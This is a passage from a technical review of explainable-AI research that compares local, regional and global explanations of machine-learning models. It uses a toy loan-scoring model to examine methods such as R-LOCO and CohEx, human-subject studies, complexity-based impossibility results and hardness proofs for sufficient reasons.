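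Amoukou and Brunel's main argument for regions is that local methods aren't as local as they seem. Consider a model that returns x₁ + x₂ when a switch feature x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ when it is positive. All features are independent and lie between −1 and 1. When the switch is negative, x₃ and x₄ have no effect on the output. They still get Shapley values, because in half of the orders in which features can be added, x₃ comes before the switch, when the model might still use it. The formula gives ¾·x₁ for x₁ and ¼·x₃ for x₃. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.9, the inactive feature x₃ gets 0.225, while the active feature x₁ gets only 0.15.

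They tested how often each method's top-ranked features were the ones the model used for a given case. The table gives averages over 50 runs for this model and two more complicated ones.

| Method | Switch between sums | Switch between curved terms | Switches between products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| The same importance measure, applied globally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
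| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO's lead is large, but the test favours it. The test defined the right answer as the features active in the case's own region, whereas Shapley values compare a case with the whole population. The 41 per cent for Shapley values is also surprisingly low. With exact values of ¾ and ¼, as calculated above, the two active features should fill about 80 per cent of the top two places. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the experiment estimated or scored the values.

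The results were closer on real data. Amoukou and Brunel zeroed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much a boosted-tree model's performance fell. R-LOCO did best throughout on a diabetes data set. On California house prices, it did best for the three most important features, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that.

R-LOCO fails on the loan model. If either job type or income is removed, the best prediction for every applicant is 0. Every applicant therefore has the same list of importances, (1, 1), and there is nothing to cluster. Amoukou and Brunel discuss a similar function, x₂ multiplied by the sign of x₁, and propose adding the direction of each error to the list. For the lender, this would split applicants by their score, +1 or −1, rather than by job type or income, so it wouldn't explain the score. The proposal seems to fail for their own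 function too, because the same output can occur whether x₁ is positive or negative.

### Local explanations computed within a group

Meng and colleagues start from the problem that local explanations averaged within a group still reflect the model's behaviour outside it. Two models that agree on all salaried applicants could therefore get different explanations for those applicants. Their method, CohEx, recomputes the local explanations using only the cases in the group.

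In the loan model, the salaried applicant with a steady income gets 0.5 for each feature when compared with all applicants, but 1 for income and 0 for job type when compared only with other salaried applicants. The second result matches the formula for her group exactly. But the salaried applicant with a variable income gets −1 for income in that comparison, so a signed average over the group would still be 0. Regional summaries can hide effects in the same way as global ones unless they use absolute values or show the whole curve.

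CohEx begins with randomly chosen centres and assigns each case to the nearest one. It computes explanations within each group, then moves, adds or removes centres so that cases in the same group have similar explanations. It repeats these two steps until the grouping stops improving. It runs the whole procedure several times from different starting points and keeps the best result. The user chooses roughly how many groups there are. Using one group gives a global explanation, while using as many groups as cases gives a local explanation for each case.

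Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on a made-up medical example, hourly bicycle rentals and images of handwritten digits. To see whether a group's explanation depended on the model's behaviour outside that group, they randomly changed the model's outputs there and measured how much the explanation changed. For bicycle rentals, the change was 0.50 with CohEx, 2.53 with a version of REPID and 3.60 with VINE. In the medical example, only CohEx found a region where family history mattered more than age.

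CohEx's groups changed from run to run. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance, repeated runs of CohEx scored 44 per cent on the bicycle data and 33 per cent on the digits data. REPID scored 100 per cent on both. An auditor could accept this instability if every run led to similar conclusions about the model. It would be harder to justify to an applicant, who might be put in a different group and given a different explanation if the method were run again.

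### Studies with users

Most experiments that compare explanation scopes ask people to judge single cases, which favours local explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two studies in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with the help of an AI prediction. When the prediction was right, people who saw local attributions had 46 per cent higher odds of deciding correctly than people who saw "model-centric" explanations. When these correct predictions had low stated confidence, the statistical model estimates that people decided correctly about 59 per cent of the time with local attributions and 49 per cent with model-centric explanations. High stated confidence had a larger effect than the type of explanation, nearly tripling the odds of a correct decision.

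However, the model-centric explanations in the loan study were anchors, which are normally considered local. Only the job study, with 96 of the participants, compared local explanations with global ones. Cau and Spano also found that when the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, local explanations made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to copy the mistake, and other people less likely. This finding is based on 133 decisions and has a p-value of 0.041, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

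The pattern was similar for doctors. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. When the advice was incorrect, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. If we take these averages at face value, global explanations would lead to more correct diagnoses only when the AI was right less than a quarter of the time. But local explanations seem to help partly because they make people agree with the AI more, which doesn't require people to understand it better.

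Data protection experts gave similar answers in *The explanation dialogues* (2025). Some found a global Shapley summary completely unhelpful for understanding a particular decision, while most found a local one helpful to some degree. This is to be expected, since a ranking of features for all applicants doesn't explain the decision about one of them.

There is less evidence on general questions. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed 49 people predictions of heart disease risk. The local explanation was the one rule that applied to the patient, and the global explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction. People rated both about equally when asked whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. But they made more mistakes with the global lists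 when they had to name the features that mattered. The error rate was 0.19 with global lists and 0.07 with local rules for an easier tree, and 0.30 and 0.13 for a harder one.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to global explanations. The correct answer for a local rule was the handful of features in that rule, but for a global list it was every feature in the tree, so participants had more features to miss. Sivaprasad and colleagues also did not test whether people could predict the model's output for another patient, which is what a global explanation should help with most. Many participants preferred the longer global lists even when they had misunderstood them, so preference is a poor guide to which kind of explanation works.

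The same caution applies to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which measured how much people felt they understood various charts. Adding text written by a language model made people feel they understood more, by about the same amount for local and global charts, but their actual understanding may not have improved.

People may benefit from having both local and global explanations. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues, studied a system that recommends research papers. In the first experiment, with 30 researchers, those who saw both kinds of explanation were more confident that they could say how the system should improve than those who saw only one. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although a second experiment with 30 people showed a similar trend. For quickly spotting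 wrong recommendations, both kinds together appeared less helpful than the global explanation alone. Nine participants in the first experiment said they forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this about the global explanation. Radensky and colleagues think the interface design may be partly responsible.

These results may be mixed partly because tasks differ in how easily people can check a prediction themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that adding global explanations helped in tasks such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend, where people had only a table of measurements and wanted to know what each one did. In text-based tasks, people could judge the prediction by reading the passage, and global explanations only added work.

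## Must a simple account of a whole model be wrong somewhere?

The decision tree for the loan model is small, covers every applicant and gets every score right. But the loan model has only two features, and Rudin's claim that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere was about models too complicated to read. Parts of this claim can be proved once "simple" and "wrong" are defined exactly. The proofs show that some models have no short and accurate global explanation, but not that these include the models people use.

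### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) judge a surrogate by its complexity, fidelity and coverage, and argue that improving one usually makes another worse. In a small example with two features, a decision tree with seven leaves agreed with a black box on 92 per cent of a grid of points. Higher fidelity over the whole grid requires a larger tree, but a small tree can achieve it over a smaller region, where the boundary between the classes has a simpler shape.

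Poyiadzi and colleagues measured coverage in their experiments as the radius of a sphere around the case being explained. In one experiment, a neural network separated two half-moon-shaped classes of points. The researchers fitted a surrogate to 2,000 points from inside the sphere, using logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary. One feature had a positive weight in the largest sphere but a negative weight in smaller ones, where the surrogate agreed with the network more often. Someone who saw only the surrogate for the largest sphere would therefore have got the feature's local effect backwards. The researchers then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. Fidelity generally fell as the radius grew, and it varied slightly more from sample to sample.

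Poyiadzi and colleagues found similar patterns with other surrogates. When they put no limit on the size of a decision tree, smaller regions led to smaller trees. On a diabetes data set, logistic regressions fitted to smaller spheres generally had higher fidelity and needed fewer non-zero weights. These demonstrations used small problems, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not how steep it is for large models. The researchers also warn against shrinking the region too far, because an accurate explanation of a tiny region would probably not be much use.

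### What the gap theorem proves

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies the trade-off between complexity and error mathematically. An explanation of a model f is any function g with the same kind of inputs and outputs. Its complexity K(g), called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. For a limit of k bits, the explanation error function is

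ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

where the error can be either the average difference between g and f or the largest one. Allowing more bits can only lower this error or leave it unchanged, and it reaches zero when k equals K(f). For the loan model, a program that always returns 0 is very short and has a largest error of 1. A program that multiplies a by b is only slightly longer and has no error.

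Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g differs from f on at least one input. This is true because if g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

This result makes Rudin's informal argument exact, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K. The result also concerns the shortest program that produces the model's outputs, so it doesn't rule out a short, exact explanation of a needlessly large model, such as a network that computes a·b.

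The theorem also does not limit how small the error can be. Suppose the lender's program looks up each application number in a table with a million entries and adds the arbitrary amount it finds there, always below 0.001, to the score. Any program that reproduces these scores exactly must contain the information in the table, so K(f) is millions of bits. The explanation "the score is a·b" is much simpler and is wrong for almost every applicant, but always by less than 0.001.

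Rao tries to close this gap with a lower bound on the largest error. The bound is the smallest possible difference between a correct output and any other output. For a model that answers only yes or no, a much simpler explanation must therefore get at least one case wrong, though possibly only one in a billion. For a model that returns scores, the bound is zero, because another score can be arbitrarily close to the correct one.

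Kolmogorov complexity has problems as a measure of simplicity. No program can compute it for every function, so an auditor generally can't tell how close an explanation is to the theoretical limit. It also doesn't measure how easily people understand something, although Rao interprets it as the mental effort that understanding requires. For example, a long table of postal charges is easy to use, but nobody may be able to predict the outputs of a short program that scrambles its input just by reading it.

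### Counting cells

Counting gives a better argument that global explanations are difficult. Suppose a model has d features, each between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any one feature. Suppose also that we allow the explanation to be off by at most 0.1.

One way to explain such a model is to divide the input space into cells with sides of 0.2 and assign each cell the model's output at its centre. No point in a cell is more than 0.1 from the centre on any feature, so the error is at most 0.1. Each feature needs five intervals, so d features need 5^d cells.

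| Features | Cells for an error of 0.1 | Cells for an error of 0.05 | Share of the input space in one of the larger cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 4% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10 billion | 0.00001% |

Rao proves a general version for Lipschitz functions, whose slope never exceeds some limit L. With d features, the number of bits needed for an error of δ is at most on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ). The first factor is the number of cells, and the logarithm is the number of bits needed to store a value for each. This bound grows as a power of 1/δ when d is fixed, but it grows exponentially with d.

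This shows that so many cells are enough, but it doesn't rule out a smaller explanation. Rao also states a lower bound for every Lipschitz function, but it can't be right as stated, because a constant function is Lipschitz and a very short program explains it perfectly.

A sound lower bound needs a harder set of functions. One such set contains functions that are 0 except for a bump in each cell, which reaches either +0.1 or −0.1 at the centre and returns to 0 at the edges. There are 2^(5^d) of these functions, one for each choice of bump directions. Any two differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be less than 0.1 away from both, and each function needs its own explanation. But there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, as Rao points out, so some of these functions need at least 5^d bits. With ten features, that is 9,765,625 bits, or about 1.2 megabytes.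 More than 999 in 1,000 of the functions need at least 9,765,615 bits.

A local explanation can avoid this exponential growth. If an applicant's score is 0.4, everyone who differs from her by at most 0.1 on each feature has a score between 0.3 and 0.5. The single number 0.4 therefore explains all their scores to within 0.1, however many features there are. Rao's theorem on local explanations generalises this to a neighbourhood of radius r, where the number of bits required is on the order of log(L·r/δ) and does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

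However, Rao's proof works only for neighbourhoods small enough for one number to suffice. For larger ones, it divides the neighbourhood into cells but doesn't count the space needed to store their values. With ten features, a neighbourhood three cells wide along each feature contains 3^10 = 59,049 cells, so the space needed again grows exponentially with the number of features.

The local explanation is also short because it contains so little information. With ten features, it covers about one ten-millionth of the possible inputs, and its single number doesn't identify any features. The comparison shows how much longer an explanation can get when it has to cover more inputs, but it doesn't show that a useful local explanation is always short.

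### Models that need fewer cells

The functions with bumps are worst cases, because the model's output in one cell gives no information about its output in the next. Models that people train usually have more structure. Suppose the score is the average of ten curves, one for each feature, and no curve has a slope above 1. This model meets the condition for the cell count, so the grid would use 9,765,625 values. But five values are enough to describe each curve to within 0.1, so fifty values describe the whole model to within 0.1. This is why additive models can be readable even when they have many features.

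A model may also use only a few of its features. If the score depends on two of the ten, 25 cells suffice.

Simple explanations can also be more accurate on real data, because features tend to vary together and so real cases rarely fill the whole space of possible inputs. Rao shows that if the data lie on a structure with fewer dimensions, the number of cells needed for a small average error depends on that lower number of dimensions. For ten features whose values all lie on a two-dimensional surface, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by about four, rather than by 1,024. But this result covers only inputs that occur in the data, so an explanation built this way may be badly wrong for an unusual applicant.

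These exceptions weaken what Rao calls a regulatory impossibility theorem, under which no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read and negligible error. Its proof relies on the lower bound that can be zero for scores and a single wrong case for yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show that the error must be more than negligible. The bump functions do support the narrower claim that, if developers may use any model, some of the models they could choose have no short explanation with a largest error below 0.1. Regulators would still need to find out whether a given credit model is one of them.

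### When the applicants change

An explanation with a few errors may seem good enough if they are rare. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a modest change in the data can make such errors common. The theorem compares an explanation with the true model on some original data, where their average losses differ by at most s. It assumes that there is a region where the explanation's average loss is higher than the model's by at least t. If a share λ of the new data comes from that region and the rest is distributed as before, then

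extra loss of the explanation on the new data ≥ λ·t − s

Li measures loss against true outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to fidelity if the model's outputs are treated as the correct answers. Suppose 98 per cent of the lender's applicants are salaried. The explanation "the score equals b", which fails for the self-employed, has a fidelity of 98 per cent. The lender then advertises to freelancers, and the freelancers this attracts make up a fifth of all applicants, while the other four fifths are distributed as before. Here s is 0.02, t is 1 and λ is 0.2, so by the theorem, the error rate must be at least 18 per cent. The actual rate is 21.6 per cent, so fidelity has dropped to 78.4 per cent although the lender's model has not changed.

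This is a real risk for global surrogates, because lenders enter new markets and developers usually report fidelity as an average. But the argument depends on the assumption that a region with large errors exists. Li concludes that every simplifying explanation fails under some change in the data, which is too strong if "fails" means a large error. In the example with the table of small amounts, the formula a·b is always off by less than 0.001, so no change in the mix of applicants can raise its average error above 0.001. Limiting the largest error therefore gives protection against such changes that a low average error does not.

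Li recommends combining many explanations instead of relying on one, which may reduce errors that the individual explanations don't share. But the combination is itself an explanation, so the theorem still applies to it if it is wrong in some region.

### A tree that nobody writes out

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, try to combine the advantages of local and global explanations. They give each case a short local explanation and make sure that all of these explanations fit one decision tree for the whole model. The tree may be far too large to write out, but explaining one case requires only one path through it. For example, a tree with 30 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a billion leaves.

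The local explanations are certificates. A certificate is a set of features whose values nearly settle the prediction, much like the conditions of an anchor. For an allowed error of ε, at most a share ε of the cases with the same values on those features may get a different prediction. To find a certificate, the algorithm works down the imaginary tree:

1. It measures the model's noise sensitivity, which is the chance that the prediction changes when each feature has a small probability of being redrawn at random.
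2. It estimates how much fixing each feature would lower this sensitivity on average, and asks about the feature that lowers it most.
3. It fixes that feature at the value it has in the case being explained, and repeats the search among the remaining features until it reaches a set depth.
4. It queries the model on random cases that share the fixed values. If too many of them get a different prediction, it returns no certificate.

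The next question depends only on the answers so far, so every applicant starts with the same question, and two applicants get the same questions until their answers differ. Anchors found separately for each applicant are not connected in this way.

The loan model shows why the algorithm measures noise. Suppose the application form also has 18 questions whose answers don't affect the score. The usual search for anchors adds whichever feature raises precision most. But fixing job type alone leaves precision at 50 per cent, as does fixing any one irrelevant feature, so this rule doesn't favour job type. Blanc and colleagues point out that for models like this, the search can end up including every irrelevant feature.

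Noise sensitivity does distinguish them. If each feature has a 10 per cent chance of being redrawn, it has a 5 per cent chance of changing. The score changes only if exactly one of job type and income changes, and the probability of that is 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 9.5 per cent. Fixing job type lowers this to 5 per cent, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 9.5 per cent. The algorithm therefore tests job type or income first, and the other one next.

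Blanc and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a certificate with an error of at most ε in at least a 1 − δ share of cases. The certificate's size depends on ε, δ and the average size of the smallest error-free certificates (C), but not on the total number of features. Earlier methods were either slow or had no such guarantee.

The guarantee is of little practical use so far. Multiplying out the steps of the proof gives a size limit that grows roughly as C^6 / (ε^30 · δ^27). If C is 2 and both ε and δ are 0.1, the limit is more than 10^58 features, before counting constant factors. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but Blanc and colleagues report no experiments. Their proof also assumes that each feature has only two possible values and that all combinations of values are equally likely, which is rarely true of loan applicants.

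Even if the method worked well in practice, it wouldn't produce a global explanation that anyone could read in full. A regulator could look at the first few levels of the tree to see which questions come first for everyone, but she would still have to follow many separate paths to learn what the model does after that. The method mainly improves on ordinary local explanations by making them consistent with each other.

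### Global and local surrogates of the same networks

The theorems don't establish how much global and local fidelity differ for actual models. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same neural networks. They asked 54 people to rank Italian recipes and trained a network for each person to predict which of two recipes that person would prefer, or that the preference was uncertain. They chose the ten most accurate networks and used the program ILASP to fit a short list of rules to each. A rule might reward recipes with more meat or penalise difficult ones.

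For the global surrogates, ILASP learned rules from 105 random pairs of recipes, and the researchers tested the rules on 105 other pairs. For the local surrogates, they picked 100 pairs and made 105 slightly altered copies of each. ILASP learned a separate list of rules from each set of copies, and the researchers tested each list on its original pair. They also varied the standard deviation of the random noise in the copies, where less noise gave a smaller neighbourhood.

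| Surrogate | Fidelity | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Local, noise of 1 | 65.8% | 2.6 |
| Local, noise of 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.4 |
| Local, noise of 0.01 | 96.8% | 1.1 |
| Local, noise of 0.001 | 98.1% | 1.0 |

With noise of 0.1 or less, the local surrogates were more faithful and shorter than the global ones. At noise of 0.1, this was also true when ILASP learned from 45 or 190 pairs instead of 105. The global surrogates' fidelity was low compared with the 86 to 96 per cent that TREPAN's trees reached, although the tasks and networks were different.

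The widest local surrogates did worse than the global ones, so making an explanation local doesn't guarantee higher fidelity in practice. In theory, the best local explanation is always at least as faithful in its neighbourhood as the best global explanation of the same complexity, because one could use the global one there. But these local surrogates had about half as many rules, and ILASP doesn't necessarily find the best surrogate.

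The highest local figures probably overstate the advantage. Fossemò and colleagues tested each local surrogate only on the pair it was meant to explain, so the 98.1 per cent figure doesn't show that the surrogate's rules hold for other pairs nearby. In the smallest neighbourhoods, more than 90 per cent of the altered copies can have the same label, which makes the correct answer easy to reproduce. The averages also leave out the 5 to 10 per cent of cases for which ILASP returned no rules.

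Smaller neighbourhoods were not better in every respect. Fossemò and colleagues also compared the rules with people's ratings of ingredients and ways of cooking. Agreement rose from 62.0 to 64.1 per cent as the noise fell from 1 to 0.1, but dropped to 58.1 per cent at 0.001. They suggest that very small neighbourhoods may cause overfitting. This is plausible, but the ratings describe the person's tastes rather than the network, so they do not directly test fidelity.

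The local surrogates also lose their advantage in size when more than one prediction needs explaining. At a noise of 0.1, explaining 100 pairs takes 100 lists with about 140 rules in total, while the global surrogate uses the same set of about five rules for all the pairs and gets roughly a quarter of them wrong.

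## Are global explanations harder to compute than local ones?

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for one common kind of explanation, local explanations are easier to find than global ones for linear models but harder to find for decision trees and neural networks. The result for trees and networks may seem surprising, since a rule for one applicant has to cover much less than a rule for everyone, but even a short, accurate explanation can be hard to find.

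Their results sort problems into complexity classes. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP contains those where every "no" has such a proof. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and the hardest in coNP are called coNP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these hardest problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none. These classes describe the worst case, so a particular model may be easy to explain even if models of its type are hard to explain in general.

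### Sufficient reasons

A local sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever the other features are. It is like an anchor that allows no exceptions. In symbols, the set S is a local sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every input z

where the input on the left takes the features in S from x and all others from z. If this holds for every x as well, S is a global sufficient reason.

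Suppose a lender approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor, so the model is "x₁ or x₂". For an applicant with both, (1, 1), either feature alone is a sufficient reason for the approval. For an applicant with neither, a sufficient reason for the rejection must include both features. The global sufficient reason must also include both, because the guarantor decides the outcome for anyone without savings.

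Bassan and colleagues compare local and global explanations on several tasks, all for models with binary features and outputs. A feature is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if removing it from any sufficient reason still leaves a sufficient reason.

| Task | Linear, local | Linear, global | Decision diagram, local | Decision diagram, global | Neural network, local | Neural network, global |
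|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete | P | Σ₂-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P | Π₂-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |

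Σ₂ contains problems where checking a proposed "yes" can require solving a coNP problem, and Π₂ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped. Computer scientists believe that both are harder than NP and coNP. Decision diagrams are like decision trees except that their branches may rejoin. Every tree is a diagram, so the entries marked P also hold for trees. The hardness results don't necessarily carry over, although Bassan and colleagues report that finding a smallest local reason is NP-complete for trees too.

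A fifth task, computing the share of inputs that keep their prediction when certain features stay fixed, is as hard locally as it is globally. It takes polynomial time for diagrams and is very hard for linear models and networks.

### Linear models

A linear model adds up points, which makes local reasons easy to check. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with five questions, worth 14, 23, 31, 47 and 0.5 points, and approves totals above 68.25. An applicant who answers "yes" to the third and fourth questions has 78 points from those two alone. The other answers can only add points, so these two are a sufficient reason for her approval. If some weights were negative, the check would still take only one sum, with each remaining answer set to its worst value.

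Now suppose the lender wants to know whether the half-point question ever matters. It matters only if an applicant can score exactly 68 points on the other four questions, which is possible because 14 + 23 + 31 = 68. If the threshold were 69.25, no combination would give 69, and the lender could drop the question. The lender can check all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, but 40 questions have more than a trillion. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use this construction to prove that the global task is hard.

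The proof depends on weights with many digits. If every question is worth a whole number of points below 1,000, then 40 questions can produce at most about 40,000 different totals, and a program can list them by adding one question at a time. So the global task is easy in practice for ordinary scorecards.

### Why the global reason is unique

The reversal for trees and networks comes from a connection between sufficient and contrastive reasons. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can flip a prediction when their values change. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason for the same prediction. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could flip the prediction while the sufficient features stayed fixed. A global sufficient reason must therefore share a feature with every contrastive reason for every input. Bassan and colleagues prove that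 the smallest set that does this is the smallest global sufficient reason. The same result holds with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped.

In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and {2,4} is a smallest set that shares an element with all three. The example illustrates what it means to meet every set, but no model could have exactly these contrastive reasons, because a model's smallest global sufficient reason is always unique. Here {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are just as small and also meet all three.

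To see why, suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction. If changing feature 1 alone flips it, feature 1 is a contrastive reason by itself. If not, then changing feature 2 next must flip it, so feature 2 is a contrastive reason by itself for the input in which feature 1 has already been changed. In the same way, every larger contrastive reason contains a feature that can flip some prediction alone. A global sufficient reason must include all such features and needs no others, so it is the set of features on which the model's output depends.

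This makes the search much easier. One starts with all the features and drops each one whose removal leaves the set sufficient, and the order doesn't affect the result. For a decision tree, one can check a set by comparing pairs of leaves. If two leaves give different predictions and their paths don't conflict on any feature in the set, the set isn't sufficient. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs. For a neural network, each check is a coNP problem, but the search needs only about one check per feature. Software for verifying networks can sometimes do these checks.

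A single decision can have many local reasons. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 smallest sufficient reasons, one for each choice of 10 conditions. These are all the same size, so finding any one of them is enough. In other models, some minimal reasons are much larger than others, and finding the smallest may require trying a huge number of sets of conditions.

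The global reason is easier to compute partly because it contains little information. For the 20 conditions, it is the list of all 20. For the loan score a·b, it is "job type and income", which leaves out what score an applicant should expect and how the two features combine. The list also doesn't distinguish a feature that matters for one applicant in a billion from one that matters for everybody. A local sufficient reason such as "salaried with a steady income, therefore +1" gives the values and the result. Because the complexity results compare tasks with such different outputs, they don't show that a full account of a network is easier to find than an account of one prediction.

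Uniqueness also depends on every combination of values being possible. If a form asks for both age and year of birth, a model that uses only age has two minimal global reasons on real applicants, age and year of birth, since each determines the other.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

A global reason that must hold without exception often includes nearly every feature. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore study reasons that need to hold only with a given probability. For one applicant and a set of features S, let v(S) be the chance that a random applicant with the same values on S gets the same prediction. The global v(S) is the average of this chance over all applicants. S is a reason at level δ if v(S) is at least δ, and δ = 1 gives the strict definition.

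For the lender who requires savings or a guarantor, suppose that half of the applicants have savings and, independently, half have a guarantor.

| Features in S | Local v(S) for an applicant with savings but no guarantor | Global v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Savings | 1 | 0.75 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For this applicant, adding the guarantor feature to the empty set lowers v(S) from 0.75 to 0.5, because people without a guarantor are less likely to get a loan. Adding a feature can't lower the global value. If a share p of a group gets approved, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)², and splitting the group into smaller ones never lowers the average of this probability.

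The table also shows that a minimal global reason need not be unique when δ is below 1. At δ = 0.7, savings and guarantor are each a minimal global reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal global reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Finding one of them is still easy, because adding a feature never lowers the global value. One can remove features one at a time until removing any remaining feature would bring v(S) below δ. At that point, removing several at once would also bring it below δ.

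The same search can fail for local explanations. Suppose a model approves everyone except those who fail exactly one of three conditions, and each condition holds independently half of the time. For an applicant who meets all three, v is 1 with all three features in the set, 0.5 with any two, and 0.625 with none. At δ = 0.6, the search stops at three features because removing any one lowers v below δ, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

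For decision trees with independent features, this gives a polynomial-time method for finding a minimal global reason, while finding a minimal local one is NP-hard. If v(S) is measured on a fixed data set, the global method takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, because it only requires counting the cases that agree. The local task remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. A reason is minimal if no proper subset of it would suffice, so a smaller reason with other features may exist.

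Finding the smallest reason is harder, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a greedy search, which adds the most helpful feature at each step, can come close. They use two properties that the global values have when features are independent. For sufficient reasons, v is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the table, savings add 0.125 to the empty set and 0.25 once the guarantor is included. For contrastive reasons, the corresponding value, the chance that redrawing the features in S changes the prediction, is submodular, meaning that a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the loan model, redrawing job type changes the score half the time, and redrawing income as well doesn't raise this chance.

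On a fixed data set, the greedy search finds a global contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. For sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how much more a feature adds late in the search than early. The formula for this factor fails if some feature adds nothing on its own, as in the loan model. For local explanations, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even when the data set has one case. These size guarantees assume independent features, which real tables of applicants almost never have.

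### When the data are sparse

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that when there are many features, a data set covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. An explanation fitted to the data set may miss how the model combines features.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model's output depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to 20 questions is even, and the data consist of 1,000 applicants with random answers. Knowing 14 of the answers doesn't help to predict the output, so the true v for those 14 is 0.5. But 14 answers have 16,384 combinations, so most applicants have a combination that nobody else in the data has, and are compared only with themselves. Measured on the data, v is about 0.985, so someone relying on the data would accept 14 useless answers as a nearly perfect global reason.

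Koriche and Bounia instead query the model on invented inputs drawn from the whole space, with each feature drawn independently. They fix the maximum number of features, k, and look for the set K with the highest global v. Like SPEX, their method treats the model as a sum of terms, one for each set of features that matters. For a model with outputs +1 and −1 and yes-or-no features, they prove that

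v(K) = ½ · (1 + W(K))

where W(K) is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that use only features in K. The loan score has the single term a·b with coefficient 1. With job type alone, W is 0 and v is ½, while with both features W and v are both 1.

The algorithm divides the possible terms into groups according to whether they include the first feature, then the second, and so on. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group and discards groups where the sum is small. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so only a limited number of groups can remain at any stage. The algorithm then removes features that have little weight in the remaining terms and tries every set of at most k of the others. With high probability, the result is within a chosen error ε of the best possible v. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows exponentially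 with k.

In tests on artificial models, a greedy search did badly when features mattered only in combination. One model returned 1 whenever a certain feature was 1, and otherwise returned the parity of a hidden set of other features. The greedy search picked that single feature first and usually stopped, because no member of the hidden set helped on its own. It ended with an error of ¼ in 28 of the 30 runs where the hidden set had at least two features. The new method found all the relevant features in all 40 of its runs.

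The difference was much smaller for neural networks trained on nine real data sets with 8 to 20 features. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but the greedy search's v was never more than 0.018 below the best. For sets of five features, the new method took 4 to 41 minutes on the five data sets reported in detail, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second. But the new method was more consistent, returning the same set in all six runs for each of the 45 combinations of data set and feature-set size, while the greedy search did so for only 24.

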